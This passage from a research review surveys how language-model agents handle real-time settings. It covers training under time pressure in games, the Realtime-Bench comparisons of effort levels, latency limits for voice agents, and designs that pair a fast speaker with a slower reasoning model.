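Training under time pressure gives the biggest gain at every speed. New observations help mostly at 200 tokens per change, probably because a model with only 50 or 100 has little room to use them. Raising the pressure gradually helps most at the higher speeds. The size of each gain also depends on the order in which the techniques are added, since the last one has less left to improve.

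The next table shows how training changed the way agents failed on the new Frogger task, in which the frog has to cross the road and come back. It compares the full method with a model trained without a clock and with a fixed-budget model, which had to act within every interval.

| Training | Tokens per change | Won | Failed by waiting too long | Failed by a wrong move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clock | 400 | 49.2% | 50.8% | 0.0% |
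| No clock | 50 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed budget | 400 | 97.2% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Fixed budget | 50 | 24.2% | 0.0% | 75.8% |
| All three techniques | 400 | 94.6% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| All three techniques | 50 | 69.3% | 19.0% | 11.7% |

At 50 tokens per change, a car always hit the model trained without a clock before it could make a wrong move. The fixed-budget model always moved in time, but usually badly. The model with all three techniques could think for more than 50 tokens by letting several changes pass when waiting was safe. At 400 tokens per change, this didn't help, and the fixed-budget model did slightly better.

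Both kinds of model that learned to reason under time pressure matched or beat a model trained to output actions without reasoning, even at the highest pressure. On familiar tasks, the full method had an average advantage of 33 percent and the fixed budget had one of 15 percent. The model without reasoning also lost more of its reward on new tasks, which suggests that it had learned moves for particular games rather than how to work out a move.

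This finding applies to models that practised reasoning at that speed. Raising the effort setting on an ordinary model may not help in a fast environment, since the model trained without a clock reasoned well but earned almost nothing.

AgileThinker did poorly in this study, averaging 18 percent of the reward on the new tasks, but the conditions were very different from those of its original test. Both threads used a model with 4 billion parameters, far smaller than DeepSeek's, and the games changed every 50 to 400 tokens instead of every 4,000 to 32,000. At 100 tokens per second, that is a change every half second to four seconds instead of every 40 seconds to five minutes. In the original test, a reactive thread limited to 500 tokens did badly, and here the whole interval was shorter than that. The model inside AgileThinker had also trained without time pressure.

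Schneider and colleagues tested only one small model in simple games, and they measured time in tokens. Their gradual schedule also requires control over how fast the environment changes, which a developer has in a simulator but not on a live website.

Research on agents that don't use language models also supports letting the agent decide how long to think. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) studied agents that search through possible moves, where a longer search gives a better move but delays it. In five real-time environments, an agent that chose its search length at each step did better than agents with any fixed length.

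### Current models on websites and in games

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on 30 web tasks and 20 games that keep changing while the model thinks. In one task, the agent must win a live auction without exceeding $3,600. The model receives a screenshot every second, with labels for the things it can click. If it takes five seconds to decide, it skips the screenshots in between.

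The table shows the average success rate over three real-time runs and the average time per decision for the nine models that ran at both low and high effort.

| Model | Success, low → high effort | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.0% → 42.7% | 3.3 → 4.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.3% → 24.7% | 2.7 → 3.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% → 10.7% | 4.5 → 5.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 16.0% → 16.7% | 5.5 → 6.5 |
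| Claude Opus 5 | 15.3% → 12.7% | 3.7 → 5.2 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 15.3% → 9.3% | 1.6 → 2.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 13.3% → 6.7% | 5.0 → 7.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 13.3% → 10.7% | 3.3 → 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.7% → 10.0% | 3.4 → 3.5 |

High effort lowered the success rate of six models by 2.7 to 7.3 percentage points. The other three gained only one or two successful runs out of 150. On long office and programming tasks, by contrast, the higher effort level nearly always did at least as well.

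To test whether the delay was responsible, Tang and colleagues reran six of the models with the environment paused during each decision. High effort then helped all six. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 42 to 58 percent, and Claude Opus 5 from 62 to 70. So the extra reasoning improved the models' decisions, but in real time the delay outweighed the benefit.

They also used a simulated clock that advances one second for every 64 tokens, which removes differences in serving speed. With this clock, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 44 percent at low effort to 30 percent at high effort, while Kimi K3's rose from 24 to 36. These are changes of seven and six tasks out of 50, so luck may explain part of them. At low effort, giving the models more tokens per second generally helped. Opus's score rose from 30 percent at 32 tokens per second to 56 percent at 128, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose only from 56 to 58,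 which suggests that Gemini was already brief.

Speed alone isn't enough either. GPT-Realtime-2, which OpenAI built for live speech, decided in less than half the time GPT-6 Astra took but succeeded only a little over a third as often at low effort.

Twenty-seven people tried the same tasks. They won 72.0 percent of the games, while the best agent won 31.7 percent. They acted every 0.87 seconds on average, and the agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. On the web tasks, however, people succeeded 7.3 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 52.2 percent. Tang and colleagues think that people needed longer to understand the unfamiliar rules. An agent can therefore react too slowly to a moving car and still work through a page of conditions much faster than a person.

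A language model reviewed the failed runs and assigned a main cause to 2,326 of them. In 19 percent of these, the agent thought for too long and missed the moment to act. In the board game Gomoku, for example, Gemini 3.8 Flash's reasoning mentioned the 10-second limit for a move, but the model kept rechecking coordinates and spent 12.5 seconds and 1,501 tokens on its first move. Another 13 percent came from waiting when it was time to act or acting when it was time to wait, and 9 percent came from missing a change on the screen. The rest had causes such as wrong clicks and unfinished tasks, so thinking less would not have prevented most of the failures.

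### How little time a conversation allows

Speech is the real-time setting most people will encounter. *When Patients Cut In* (2026), a safety test of clinical voice agents, treats about one second as the practical limit for the language model to produce its first token, since speech recognition and synthesis add their own delays. The paper therefore tested all four of its models with reasoning turned off.

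A single model has to give up some quality to stay within that limit. The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet* cites measurements by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 95.9 percent on an audio reasoning test and took 2.98 seconds to respond at high thinking, compared with 70.5 percent and 0.96 seconds at minimal thinking. In *Don't Wait to Reply* (2026), Qwen3 models in simulated medical consultations did best with about 400 reasoning tokens per reply, which took about four seconds.

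The loss also shows up in whole tasks. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) gave voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI 278 customer service tasks, such as exchanging an order or changing a flight. The agents completed 31 to 51 percent with clear audio. With noise, accents and interruptions, they completed 26 to 38 percent and reacted in 0.90 to 1.15 seconds on average. In text, GPT-5 with reasoning completed 85 percent, and GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before it answers, completed 54 percent.

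With clear audio, the best voice agent thus performed close to a text model that doesn't reason, which suggests that the lack of time to think explains much of the gap. It isn't the only cause, because GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 differ in more than reasoning, and the voice agents often misheard names and email addresses even when callers spelled them out.

### The Talker and the Reasoner

Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić (2024) proposed an early way around the limit in *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow*. They split a sleep-coaching agent into a Talker, which replies to the user, and a Reasoner, which plans, calls tools and keeps a record of the user's problems and goals. The two communicate through a shared memory. When the user writes, the Talker reads the latest record and answers at once, even if the Reasoner is still updating it.

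This works while the coach is getting to know the user, because a slightly old record is good enough for the next question, but it fails when the user wants a real plan. In one conversation, the user asked for help with noise and light in the bedroom while the record still showed the coach getting to know them. The Talker immediately produced a generic list, and the user had to ask again for steps and resources. Christakopoulou and colleagues call this a snap judgement. Their remedy is to make the Talker wait whenever the record shows that the conversation has reached the planning stage, but that depends on the record being up to date.

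They published example conversations but didn't measure delay or success. Both parts used the same model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, so they differed in role and waiting time, not in model size.

### Speaking while a slower model works

By 2026, voice agents commonly paired a fast speaker with a slow worker. Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* advertises models that handle background tasks while they speak. The runtime in the *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (2026) passes requests, progress and results between a model that talks to the user and an agent that does the work.

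*SALMONN-duo* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates such a system, in which an 8-billion-parameter speech model listens and talks at the same time. As it starts to speak, the model decides whether to answer alone or hand the request to a larger model. If it hands over, it says something brief and stays available while the larger model works. The simulated delay was 1.5 to 2.5 seconds per call to the larger model, so a request needing four calls took 6 to 10 seconds.

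The test used 100 customer service tasks from *τ-Voice*. The system used GPT-5.2 as its larger model and was compared with GPT-realtime-1.5, OpenAI's voice model.

| System | Tasks completed | Replies handed to the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime-1.5 | 64% | – |
| SALMONN-duo, supervised training only | 57% | 48.1% |
| The same, but always handing over | 65% | 100% |
| SALMONN-duo after reinforcement learning | 64% | 62.7% |

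The final version came within one task of the total reached by always handing over to the larger model, and it used that model for more than a third fewer replies. Its reward counted completed tasks and penalised made-up facts, broken company rules and handovers in which the larger model used no tools. Without that last penalty, the system handed over 71.8 percent of its replies and completed 63 percent of the tasks.

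The system still had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-realtime-1.5 (0.72 compared with 0.55). The test was also easier than a real phone call, because callers didn't interrupt and the larger model received a perfect transcript. In a separate test with interruptions, the system answered the caller's questions in the right order 87.8 percent of the time.

The small model chose which questions to hand over better than chance on TriviaQA, but not on HotpotQA. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, it got 68.5 percent right alone and 80.2 percent when it could hand questions over to GPT-4o, which it did for a quarter of them. Handing over a random quarter would give about 75 percent, assuming that the small model always relayed GPT-4o's answer correctly. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several linked facts, it handed over 61.3 percent of the questions and got 46.1 percent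 right, no better than the roughly 48 percent that random choice would give.

While the larger model works, the speaker has to fill the silence. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) describes a voice agent that speaks a preset message for each tool, such as one about looking up an order. The message should last about as long as the tool takes, so a developer can leave it out for fast tools. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) replaces stock phrases with short updates based on the reasoning completed so far. At 40 tokens per second, this kept the perceived delay low for most questions, though a few still left a noticeable silence, and accuracy was comparable to finishing all the reasoning before speaking.

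A filler phrase can also make a slow agent look fast in a test. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) therefore separately measures the time until the agent says anything, the time until its first tool call and the time until it delivers the answer. An agent that says "let me check" after half a second and answers after eight seconds is fast by the first measure and slow by the last. Raising the effort of the background model should mainly change the last.

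*Don't Wait to Reply* proposes another option, in which the model thinks before the user has finished or even started the next message. This uses time when nobody is waiting, but the model may prepare for a question the user never asks.

Suppose a customer phones the shop in the billing example to ask why the total on the receipt is a cent too high. The speaker could make a snap judgement and say the receipt is right. If it instead says it will check how the shop rounds the tax and passes the question to the larger model, that model has time to look at the order, and the caller knows why there is a wait.

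But the caller may change the request during that wait. SALMONN-duo's larger model works from a copy of the conversation made at handover, so it doesn't receive a later request to cancel the order instead. The same weakness made R1's plans useless in Snake, and here the outdated action might be a refund. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes a runtime that links every follow-up question, permission request and result to the task it came from, so the speaker can match a late result to the right request. A developer can test for the problem by having simulated callers change their minds while the slow model is working. The developer can also make the agent check any action that is hard to undo against the caller's latest words.
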